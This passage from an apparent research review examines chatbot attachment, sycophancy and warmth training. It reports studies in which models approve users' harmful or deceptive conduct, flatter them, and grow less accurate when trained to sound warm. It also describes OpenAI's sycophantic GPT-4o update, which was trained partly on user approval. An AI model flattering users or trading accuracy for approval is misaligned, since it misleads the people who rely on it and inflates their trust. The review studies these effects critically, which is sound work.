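Even a small average effect could mean a large one for the most attached users. Suppose the steering vector could affect helpfulness ratings only by making people more attached. It raised separation distress by 6.0 points, and the data are compatible with a rise in helpfulness ratings of up to 2.3 points, or about 0.38 points for each point of distress. Two participants whose distress differed by 50 points could then differ by about 19 points in how helpful they found the model. That is close to the upper limit under this assumption, and the most likely difference is near zero. But an intervention that raises attachment by only six points is a weak test of the effects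 of much stronger attachment.

The trial also did not measure how capable participants thought the model was. Participants were not asked how often it was right, and few of the topics had answers that could be checked. Each week could have ended with a short quiz for the model, with participants estimating its score beforehand. Comparing the estimates with the actual scores would have measured the calibration gap directly.

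One result does come close to measuring how people judge the model's abilities. Participants were asked each week whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations. For half of them, it started afresh every day and could not remember them. In that half, people with a relationship-seeking version rated its memory 13.2 points higher than people with a relationship-avoiding one, so they overestimated it more.

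That doesn't establish that attachment was the cause. When a chatbot talks like an old friend, even a stranger reading the transcript might conclude that it remembers the user. Participants were also asked how the chatbot seemed, so some may have described an impression they didn't believe. Still, the memory result shows that a general rating of helpfulness can stay flat while a specific belief about the model's abilities becomes less accurate.

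### Reliance without a better opinion

People relied slightly more on the relationship-seeking versions even though they did not find them more helpful. This suggests that attachment can lead people to rely on a model more without changing how useful they say it is. If so, asking users how useful a model is would be a poor way to find out whether they depend on it too much.

The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on helpfulness. The reliance score combined two statements, one about wishing to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and the other about having used its information or acted on its advice that week. Only the second describes behavior, and participants reported it themselves. Someone who misses a chatbot will naturally want to talk to it more, so part of the 2.7-point rise may just reflect attachment. The rise was also barely statistically significant.

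Topic had a larger effect. Participants who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who debated policy, but found the conversations 4.3 points less helpful. An obvious reason for the higher reliance is that people can act on a suggestion about sleep more easily than on an argument about taxation. Reliance and judged helpfulness can therefore move in opposite directions, though fondness need not be the cause.

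As a behavioural measure, Kirk and colleagues told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Saying goodbye took extra time and earned no extra pay, but 44% did it. These participants had reported much more separation distress than the others (66 points against 36).

But participants did not say goodbye reliably more often to the relationship-seeking versions than to the avoiding ones, because many also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those who did, 16% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% at the other doses. A goodbye may therefore reflect good manners or curiosity as well as attachment. The trial also included weekly tasks in which participants discussed moral dilemmas and charitable donations with the chatbot. The researchers plan to publish those results separately, and they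 should provide better evidence about conduct than the reliance score can.

### One conversation compared with twenty

To measure the effect of repeated sessions, the researchers ran a second study with 1,506 different people from the same pool. These participants had one 30–40 minute session, with the same five doses, and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

In this single-exposure group, the dose had no detectable effect on belief in AI consciousness (+0.9 points) or on the wish for AI companionship in the future (+1.3). After a month of conversations, the differences were 4.9 and 5.8 points. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session.

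Kirk and colleagues point out that they did not randomly assign people to one study or the other. The month-long group also answered the questions about beliefs and future companionship right after their last conversation, while the single-exposure group had gone weeks without one. Some of the difference in those answers may therefore come from how recently people had talked to the chatbot, not how often. The goodbye comparison avoids this problem because both groups made the choice at the end of a session.

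### First impressions overstate lasting appeal

In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the avoiding versions rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from people finding the avoiding versions more engaging over time.

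Developers typically train models on preferences that people express after a single interaction, when relationship-seeking is most appealing. On the first day of the trial, friendliness appeared nearly three times as valuable as it did a month later, which is a reason to collect ratings over several sessions. Engagement and attachment both peaked at the moderate dose of +0.5 and were lower at +1. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as Llama at a dose of +0.28, already fairly close to the peak.

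Early ratings of the relationship-seeking versions were misleading about enjoyment but not about usefulness, since the difference in helpfulness stayed near zero throughout. Early ratings of personal conversations were misleading about both. The judged helpfulness of these conversations fell by 0.28 points per session relative to policy debates, or about five points from the first session to the last.

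Users can stay attached to a chatbot even as they enjoy it less. Separation distress rose over the month, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. But they felt less connected and understood each week, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They used only the direction of each person's estimated trends, however slight, so the group probably includes many people whose feelings hardly changed.

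### Stronger bonds, chosen companions and abler models

Participants in the trial were on average still closer to seeing their chatbot as a tool than as a friend. People who use chatbots by choice can be closer to seeing them as friends. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), 42% of 331 continuing users described their chatbot as a supportive companion in a follow-up survey, and 41% described it as a tool or assistant. Averages over the general population can also hide a vulnerable minority. Dolan mentions a study in which users who worry about rejection in human relationships reported more problematic chatbot use, particularly if they saw the AI as humanlike.

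Choosing a chatbot seems to affect how people rate it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI. They then assigned each person at random to one or the other for five minutes. Only those who had preferred the AI rated its support above a human's. Participants in Kirk's trial did not choose their version of the chatbot, so the trial may underestimate how highly companion users rate their own chatbots.

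But attachment would not necessarily be the cause. Before the conversation began, people who chose the AI believed that it gave better advice than a human. Many users of companion apps may likewise have had a high opinion of AI before they became attached to one.

The model's age also matters. Llama-3.1-70B is a 2024 model that was much smaller than the leading models even at the time of the trial. Users now give assistants long tasks whose results they cannot easily check, so feelings can influence their estimates of the assistants' abilities more. But a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives an attached user fewer to overlook. Nobody has repeated the trial with a current model, so either effect could be larger.

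### A survey that links attachment to trust

Survey evidence seems to contradict the trial. In *Seeking With Sentiment*, Zhang and Sreepada (2026) surveyed 900 US adults who used generative AI at least twice a week. Respondents rated their emotional bond with the AI, how much they trusted its information, and how often they used it to look for information on health, science, politics and personal matters.

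Users who were more attached trusted generative AI more. With demographics, knowledge of AI, perceived risk and information-seeking held fixed, people who were one standard deviation more attached scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on trust, or about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. They also used it more often for information. This link was strongest for personal advice (0.30), followed by politics (0.21) and health (0.13), and weakest for science (0.09), where answers are easiest to check.

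The trust questions, such as whether information from generative AI is trustworthy, come closer than Kirk's helpfulness question to measuring how capable users think the AI is. But respondents used different chatbots, and Zhang and Sreepada did not measure how accurate each one was. People with better chatbots could be both more attached and rightly more trusting.

The survey also can't establish which came first. Zhang and Sreepada argue that attachment raises trust, which then leads people to seek more information from AI. Their evidence for this order is another mediation analysis. They found that trust predicted information-seeking and that information-seeking predicted trust, but both results would be expected whichever way the influence ran. They acknowledge that seeking information could foster attachment.

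Some evidence supports the reverse order. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites the trial by Fang and colleagues, in which initial trust predicted later dependence, and a survey in which more frequent use predicted stronger attachment.

Zhang and Sreepada expected attachment to matter less for people who considered AI risky, but its link with trust was stronger among them. They suggest that an emotional bond can override concern about risk. If so, knowing the dangers would offer little protection, which would be worrying. Another explanation is that people who see little risk may trust AI whether or not they are attached to it, so attachment adds less to their trust. The link was weaker among people who knew more about AI, though it did not disappear.

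Kirk's trial assigned the friendlier model at random, which avoids the problem of not knowing whether trust or attachment came first, but it did not measure trust in the model's information. The survey and trial results would be consistent if trust usually comes before attachment, or if attachment raises trust in a model's facts without making its conversation seem more helpful. In the second case, the trial's null result would be much less reassuring.

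## Flattery raises ratings and warmth training lowers accuracy

A calibration gap can widen because people's opinion of a model rises, or because the model gets worse and their opinion does not fall with it. Two studies each document one of these changes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that people think better of a chatbot that takes their side. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) found that models make more mistakes after being trained to sound warmer.

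Neither study is about attachment. But agreement and warmth are much of what makes a chatbot pleasant to talk to, so people can easily mistake their effects for effects of attachment.

### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 11,587 prompts about personal matters. A language model labelled whether each reply explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do, and human annotators checked a sample of the labels. On general advice questions, the models approved in 87% of the replies that took a clear position, while human advisers (Reddit commenters and professional columnists) approved in 39%.

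The paper reports that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, meaning 49 percentage points. On the advice questions, the models approved more than twice as often as people did. The 49-point figure also covers 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so human approval was 0% by design, and the models approved in 51% of cases. In a third set of prompts, which described deceptive, illegal or otherwise harmful conduct, the models approved 47% of the time.

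These rates exclude replies that took no clear position, which made up more than half of every model's replies to the advice questions. An earlier version of the paper, released under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the counts needed to include them. With those replies included, explicit approval falls to 12% for the human advisers, 19% for GPT-4o and 39% for GPT-5. Most models still approve more often than people do, but by a smaller margin, and two of the 11 approve less often.

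The approval is often hard to spot. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* describes a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model's reply described this as "unconventional" and attributed it to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

### Higher ratings for the chatbot that agrees

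Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 US participants. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read one reply. In one conflict, they had announced a pregnancy at a family Christmas three weeks after the host's wife had miscarried. The flattering reply told participants they were not in the wrong, while the other reply agreed with the forum that they were. The first experiment (804 people) also varied the tone of the reply, and the second (801 people) varied whether it supposedly came from an AI or a person.

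In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight turns. A hidden prompt told the model to regard the user's conduct as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

The table shows how much higher participants rated the flattering version. The percentages for trust and intention to return come from the first and third experiments, and the increases were somewhat larger in the second.

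| Rating | Increase | Points in the live chat (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | 9–15% | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in the model's competence | 6–8% | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in the model's integrity | 6–9% | 0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Intention to use it again for similar questions | 13% | 0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

Trust in competence is the closest measure of how users judge the model's ability, since it combines ratings of how capable, dependable, consistent and meticulous the model is. An increase of less than half a point on a scale from 0 to 7 is modest, but it followed a single short conversation.

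In the imagined conflicts, participants rated advice higher when it contradicted the Reddit forum's verdict. This is weak evidence of a calibration gap because the forum's verdict is itself an opinion, though a study of personal advice probably can't provide much stronger evidence. The live chat had no outside verdict, so some participants may have been right about their conflict, and the flattering model may have been correct to agree with them.

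After the live chat, participants who had talked to the flattering model also rated their own conduct 25% more favorably than the others did and were 10% less willing to make amends. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had talked to the flattering model apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

According to Stanford University, participants described the flattering and non-flattering models as objective at the same rate, which suggests that they couldn't tell the difference. The evidence for this is thin. In the earlier version, Cheng and colleagues report that 7% of participants in the flattering group and 8% in the other happened to mention objectivity when they wrote down their impressions. Some people did mistake flattery for neutral advice (one praised "helpful guidance free from bias"), but the result can't show how many, because more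 than nine in ten participants didn't raise the subject.

### How much flattery people reward

The second chatbot was instructed to disapprove of whatever the user had done, so users may have rated it lower partly because it scolded them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments lacked a neutral version, and say that participants often took neutral replies as approval.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed their opinions with an ordinary assistant, an "objective" one, or one of two flattering ones. Participants gave the ordinary assistant the highest average ratings for trust (4.26 on a five-point scale) and satisfaction (4.41), while the objective one scored 3.73 and 3.76. They also felt that the objective assistant respected them less. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared replies that ranged from critical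 to extremely flattering. Trust and perceived competence did not rise steadily with flattery, and in most conditions the most flattering replies seemed less warm than milder ones.

People seem to reward moderate agreement and punish its absence. Similarly, participants in the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues penalized a cold manner more than they rewarded an effusive one. But ordinary assistants already agree with users a great deal. When Cheng and colleagues gave unmodified GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversations from the live chat, both approved of users' conduct about as often as the flattering version did. A company that trains models on users' ratings has little reason to change this, although OpenAI withdrew one update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was too sycophantic.

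### A neutral tone, an AI label and a warning

The first experiment tested whether flattery depends on a friendly tone by writing half of the replies in the voice of a close friend and half in a neutral, machine-like tone. Tone did not reliably change how much flattery convinced people they were in the right or how much it raised their ratings of quality and competence. Flattery raised trust in the model's integrity by about 0.6 points when the tone was neutral and hardly at all when it was friendly, though this difference was barely significant. Perhaps praise seems more impartial when it sounds like it comes from a machine.

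Telling people that the reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it. In the second experiment, they trusted the competence of a supposed AI 0.56 points less than that of a supposed human, even though the replies were identical. But flattery swayed them just as much with either label. The AI label lowered ratings of good and bad advice alike, so it didn't help people prefer the better advice.

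Researchers from both teams then tested explicit warnings in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering chatbot, some of them with a banner above the chat throughout. The banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A banner saying that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered both trust in its competence and its perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations. It did not reliably reduce people's belief that they were in the right or make them more willing to repair the relationship. The warning may still have weakened that belief slightly, since the data are compatible with a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

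As in the quiz by Colombatto and colleagues, reported trust poorly predicted how much the advice influenced people. A warning can help users judge a model's ability more accurately without stopping them from acting on its bad advice.

Changing the model works better than changing the label. Stanford University reports that even telling a model to begin its output with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where the user deserved either correction or support. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic and rarely cold, so the problem persists in models newer than those of 2025. Telling them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight but made seven more likely to withhold support the user should have received. Explicitly allowing warmth in the prompt did not fully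 prevent this.

### Retraining models to sound warmer

For the *Nature* study, which did not examine users, Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in the style of a caring friend while keeping the facts unchanged. They then trained Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

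Each model answered questions in its own words before and after this training. The questions had checkable answers and covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Before the training, the models got between 4% and 35% of questions wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 in trivia.

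Some of the new errors are clearly misplaced tact. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models reply that this is a hoax, but one trained to be warm replies that it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

The researchers also added to each question a sentence or two in which the user expressed a feeling, an attitude toward the model or a mistaken belief about the answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals on the same messages.

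| Message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question from a user who admires the model | 5.2 |
| Question from a sad user | 11.9 |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models also made more errors when users expressed false beliefs, and the 11 points are the increase that warmth training added. Anger, happiness and expressions of closeness to the model did not significantly change the effect of warmth, so a user who told the model how much she valued their connection did not get noticeably worse answers for it. Sadness did make a difference, and people often turn to a companion when they are sad.

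### Why the abstract says 10 to 30 points

The abstract reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 points, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 7.4. The larger figures match the worst combinations of model and message. In the preprint, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) list each model's accuracy for 18 kinds of message, averaged over the four tests. Warmth training lowered accuracy by at least ten points in about a third of these combinations, nearly all involving Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. The largest loss was 27.5 points, when Qwen-32B answered a sad user who stated a false belief.

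GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five, lost only about 2 to 8 points. On plain questions, Mistral-Small lost 15 points and Llama-8B almost none. Readers can't use the average, let alone the abstract, to tell how much accuracy a particular model would lose from warmth training.

### What the controls rule out

Further training can damage a model whatever the training contains. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models did about as well as the originals, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the comparisons.

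Differences in answer length explained little of the effect. Warm replies averaged 734 characters and the originals 877, and a shorter reply has less room for the right answer, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

The researchers also ran two of the most widely used general tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school-level mathematics problems). Most scores changed little, and the only drop of more than three points was Llama-8B's loss of 8.6 on MMLU. Qwen-32B gained a point on MMLU, although its error rate on the plain open-ended questions had risen by almost ten points. A developer who relied on these tests would have concluded that four of the five warm models were as good as before. Refusals of harmful requests also hardly changed.

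A model's measured ability therefore depends on how it is tested. The warm models could still pick the right answer from a list, but they more often failed to give it in conversation. Part of the reason is presumably that exam questions don't involve a user's feelings, but the models also did worse on questions with no emotional content. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open which features of a task trigger the loss of accuracy. Anyone estimating a calibration gap would be safer testing the model on messages like those its users send.

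The researchers left refusals out of most of the error rates, which may exaggerate the loss of accuracy for some models. Llama-70B declined 633 medical prompts before warmth training but only 50 afterwards, according to the preprint. If it had been declining the hardest ones, the warm version was scored on a harder set. Refusals can't explain the whole result, because GPT-4o declined almost as many medical prompts after the training as before and still became less accurate.

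### Whether warmth itself is to blame

The most direct challenge to the *Nature* study came in October 2026, when Shi, Mehreen and colleagues published *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that the study lacked an obvious control, a model retrained on the same conversations with the original replies unchanged. They ran this control on three models, using 15,870 conversations from the same source.

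Retraining on the original replies lowered accuracy about as much as retraining on the warm ones, and sometimes more. Llama-8B lost 9 points on the misconceptions test either way. DeepSeek-R1 lost 14 points on trivia with the original replies and only 5 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from training on material unlike the tests, and that warmth is not the root cause.

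Several differences between the two teams' experiments could explain why this result differs from that of the cold models, which lost little or no accuracy. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations. Their untouched replies came from an old version of ChatGPT, so a newer model trained on them may have learned some of the older model's mistakes. In the *Nature* study, GPT-4o had rewritten the cold and warm replies. At least two of Shi and colleagues' models were also small, with about 8 billion parameters, a size at which the *Nature* study had found some general damage.

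Their next experiment partly supports them. They built a smaller training set that resembled the tests and made every reply in it warm. After this training, all three models scored within two points of the originals on the misconceptions test. But on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the warm versions lost 23, 9 and 13 points. Versions that Shi and colleagues had trained to be firm, professional or warm depending on the subject did better on MASK in all three cases. So indiscriminate warmth still seems to make models less honest when honesty means resisting what the user wants, which is where this effect would be most expected.

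Prompting a model to be warm also has mixed effects on accuracy. In the *Nature* study, a prompt that asked for warmth had weaker and less consistent effects than retraining, and in the preprint it raised Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions from 78% to 83%. Shi and colleagues found that a prompt for constant warmth cut GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73% to 62%. A prompt that reserved warmth for emotional content produced the best trivia score of all the prompts they tried.

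Warmth therefore need not make a model less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues show that one simple, cheap method of training for warmth lowers accuracy, and they expect many makers of companion apps to use a similar one. They do not claim that every method would have this effect, and large developers may well preserve more accuracy. The newest of the five models in the study dates from 2024, so we can't tell from the results how much accuracy, if any, the best current models lose by being warm.

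### The gap before and after

Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of health questions correctly and its users believe it gets 85% right. The company then retrains it to be warmer, and it also becomes more agreeable.

| | Measured ability | Judged ability | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 80% | 85% | 5 points |
| After retraining, plain questions | 73% | 90% | 17 points |
| After retraining, sad users | 68% | 90% | 22 points |

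The 7- and 12-point drops in measured ability are rounded averages from the *Nature* study. The 5-point rise in judged ability is made up, because Cheng and colleagues measured trust on a scale that doesn't convert to a percentage of correct answers. The example also assumes that users don't notice the extra errors. That is plausible, since people in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, but neither study tested it.

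Even if flattery didn't raise users' estimate of the chatbot's accuracy above 85%, the gap between their estimate and its actual accuracy would grow from 5 points to 12 on plain questions and to 17 for sad users. In this example, the drop in accuracy widens the gap more than the rise in users' opinion does. A company that surveyed its users would see only their rising opinion, and one that ran MMLU might see no change.

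None of this requires attachment, since participants in the *Science* study spent at most eight turns with the chatbot.

Warmth training could hide an effect of attachment. Comparing users of different models exaggerates *c*, the effect of attachment on judged ability, if people grow attached to the more capable models. The comparison understates *c* if companies make models lovable by a method that also makes them less accurate. The most attached users would then have the least accurate models, and even an average rating of these models would be too high.

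This affects how to read the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which users became more attached to friendlier versions of a chatbot but did not rate them as more helpful. The researchers relied mainly on standard tests to establish that the versions were about equally able, and two such tests missed most of the loss in the *Nature* study. If the friendlier versions made more mistakes in conversation, their users rated a worse chatbot as equally helpful, and the calibration gap may have widened after all. This is speculation, since steering a model differs from retraining it and Kirk and colleagues ran a broader set of tests. But scores on their own sycophancy test rose steeply with friendliness, so the friendlier versions were probably less accurate at least when users stated a false belief.

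## GPT-4o: the update, the protest and the blind comparisons

Several of the experiments described so far used GPT-4o, and its history in everyday use offers another kind of evidence. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and withdrew a sycophantic version in April 2025. That August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then brought GPT-4o back within days because users protested. Nobody assigned these users to a model at random, so it is harder to tell what caused their opinions, but some had relied on GPT-4o for far longer than any of the trials lasted.

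The protest also raises the possibility, which the trials did not test, that attachment to one model distorts people's judgment of its successor. Someone who misses GPT-4o may underestimate GPT-5's abilities, which would make her calibration gap for GPT-5 negative even if she had judged GPT-4o perfectly.

### Why OpenAI released the sycophantic update

In the later stages of training, OpenAI has a model write responses to prompts, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The signals reflect whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

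The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Most of the evidence OpenAI had before the launch was favorable. The model did well on prepared tests of mathematics, programming, chat and personality. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares them with other users, people seemed to like it. The measures included thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

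Some of the expert testers who talk to each OpenAI model before launch, however, said that this model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no test for it that could have delayed the release. The company released the update because of the users' response, and later described this as the wrong call.

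User approval influenced this decision twice, since thumbs-up ratings helped train the model and then helped determine whether the training had worked. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, even if it gets that approval through flattery, so the A/B test was a much less independent check than it appeared.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". This fits the finding by Kirk and colleagues that a relationship-seeking model is most appealing at first. But the April problem became obvious after only two days of general use, so a longer A/B test that measured the same things might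 still have missed it.

The A/B test offers little evidence of attachment, because the participants had little time to bond with the new version and flattery can raise ratings within a single conversation, as it did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. OpenAI's accounts also describe how much users liked the model, not how accurate they thought it was. The company has since promised to treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good.

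### What the #Keep4o campaign complained about

On 7 August 2025, GPT-5 became the default model in ChatGPT, and most users lost access to GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes some users who had lost a working routine and others who felt bereft. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. That Sunday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model would return. He said people's attachment to particular models seemed "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology.

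*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzes the campaign on the social network X, using 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten kinds of dependence it expressed, if any. The table shows the seven most relevant kinds, and a post can count in several rows.

| What the post expressed | Posts | Share of all posts |
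|---|---|---|
| Seeing the model as more than a tool | 489 | 33.0% |
| Treating it as a companion | 334 | 22.5% |
| A one-sided emotional bond | 325 | 21.9% |
| Feeling respected, understood or validated by it | 143 | 9.6% |
| Relief from loneliness | 110 | 7.4% |
| Getting work done, including creative work | 55 | 3.7% |
| Relying on it for decisions | 1 | 0.1% |

Lai groups these results into relational attachment, which about 27% of posts expressed, and "instrumental dependency", or reliance on the model as a tool, which 13% expressed. Both appeared in 6.3% of posts. The 13% figure overstates how common practical complaints were, because Lai counts feeling respected or understood as instrumental. Of the 192 posts in that group, at most 56 concerned work or decisions. Lai included the rest because users said the model made them feel valued, which is closer to attachment.

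None of the ten categories covers the complaint that GPT-5 was less able, so even the 3.7% does not count the people who thought so, and a post that simply called the new model stupid would not appear in the table. Lai quotes users who found GPT-5 less creative, less nuanced and unreliable for complex professional tasks, including one who ran a creative business and called the loss of GPT-4o "a huge blow". The study gives no way to tell how common these views were.

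The posts also can't represent ChatGPT's users in general. They came from 381 accounts, ten of which wrote 28% of the posts, and people who post under #keep4o have already decided they want the model back. Lai adds that people on social media write for an audience and may exaggerate their grief.

Some of the most attached users made no claim about ability and valued something that tests of ability do not measure. One wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." Another had named the chatbot Rui and said that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui".

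Others were angry about losing their choice of model. Using word lists, Lai found the language of coercion, such as "forced" or "imposed", in only 31 posts. Of these, 52% also talked about rights, consent or control, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about lost choice. The 31 posts were no more likely than other posts to express grief or betrayal. The number of posts is small, and the difference may partly reflect vocabulary, since people who write "forced" are likely to write "consent" too. Still, resentment could lead someone to judge GPT-5 harshly even if they had never been attached to GPT-4o.

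### Reactions to a changed personality

Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied the same launch on Reddit and compared it with an earlier change to Replika. In February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors, Replika's maker abruptly removed erotic roleplay from the app, including for adults in other countries. As Boles reports, the researchers classified 54,861 posts from the 30 days before and after each change in forums about Replika and ChatGPT.

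The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users of both products said their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing attachment-related loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

The larger rise for Replika would fit the idea that attachment drives these reactions, since Replika is sold as a companion. But the two changes also differed in that OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance and offered users a new model, while Replika's users lost a feature that some had paid for. The rises also don't measure how many people changed their minds, because upset users post more often and contented ones may stay silent. De Freitas says he does not know how much of the effect comes from the kind of people who post,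 who may, for example, have fewer friends offline.

The Replika case is a useful contrast because its users complained about losing a partner's affection, as they saw it, rather than about a decline in the app's abilities. They were right that the app had changed. Their distress is good evidence of attachment, but almost no evidence about whether they overrated what Replika could do.

### The end of GPT-4o

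GPT-4o stayed available as an older option for another six months. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Business and education customers could keep using it in their customized chatbots until 3 April, and software developers could still reach it through the API, which lets other programs use OpenAI's models.

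The 0.1% figure suggests that the protesters were a tiny minority, and they probably were. But OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, so if the figure includes everyone who used ChatGPT, the share among people who could choose GPT-4o was higher. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when GPT-5 came out, and 0.1% of that is 700,000 people. Most people also keep a product's default model, so low use of GPT-4o doesn't establish that everyone else had compared the two and preferred GPT-5.

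### Two blind comparisons

If users preferred GPT-4o only out of loyalty, their preference should disappear when they don't know which model wrote which answer. Within two weeks of the launch, an anonymous developer had built a website where people could try this. In each of 5, 10 or 20 rounds, visitors saw one answer from each model to the same prompt and picked the better one. The site then showed them which model they had favored.

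VentureBeat reports that a slight majority of the people who posted their results on social media preferred GPT-5, but it gives no counts. These people chose both to take the test and to publish their results, and it isn't clear which model this self-selection favored. A GPT-4o enthusiast who finds she prefers GPT-5 may share the result as a funny surprise or keep quiet.

The developer also told both models to give short answers without formatting, to make them harder for visitors to recognize. This probably removed some of the expansive style that GPT-4o's admirers liked, so a visitor who voted for GPT-5 on this site might still have preferred GPT-4o's usual replies.

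Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings and training data to AI developers, ran a more careful test at its own expense. It paid 490 evaluators to hold 850 conversations about personal matters, such as sensitive life advice, venting and small talk. The evaluators wrote their own prompts, and both models answered under the labels "Model A" and "Model B", which the company shuffled for every conversation. The work took 750 hours, or about 53 minutes per conversation, partly because the evaluators had to explain their ratings in writing.

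They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of the conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% tied. Surge AI calls this a slight preference in one place and a "clear preference" in another.

A short calculation shows that the lead is too small to be called clear. Out of 850 conversations, 48% is 408 votes for GPT-4o and 43% is about 366 for GPT-5, which makes 774 votes without the ties. If the evaluators had no preference on average, each of these votes would be like the toss of a fair coin. GPT-4o could then expect 387 votes, with a standard deviation of half the square root of 774, or about 13.9. The number of standard deviations between the actual result and the expected one is

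z = (408 − 387) / 13.9 ≈ 1.5

Chance alone would produce a lead at least this large, for one model or the other, about 13% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if z reaches 1.96. Surge AI rounded its percentages, so the true lead could be anything from 34 to 51 votes, but z would still be only between 1.2 and 1.8. GPT-4o won 52.7% of the votes that went to either model, with a 95% interval of about 49% to 56%, which includes an even split.

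The calculation also assumes that the votes are independent, but 490 people held the 850 conversations, so some voted more than once. An evaluator who dislikes emoji will probably vote against them each time. The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of conversations per person and *r* is the correlation between one person's votes. Here *m* averages 1.73. If *r* were 0.3, which is a guess, the variance would grow by 22% and z would fall to about 1.4. z would fall further if a few people had held a large share of the conversations.

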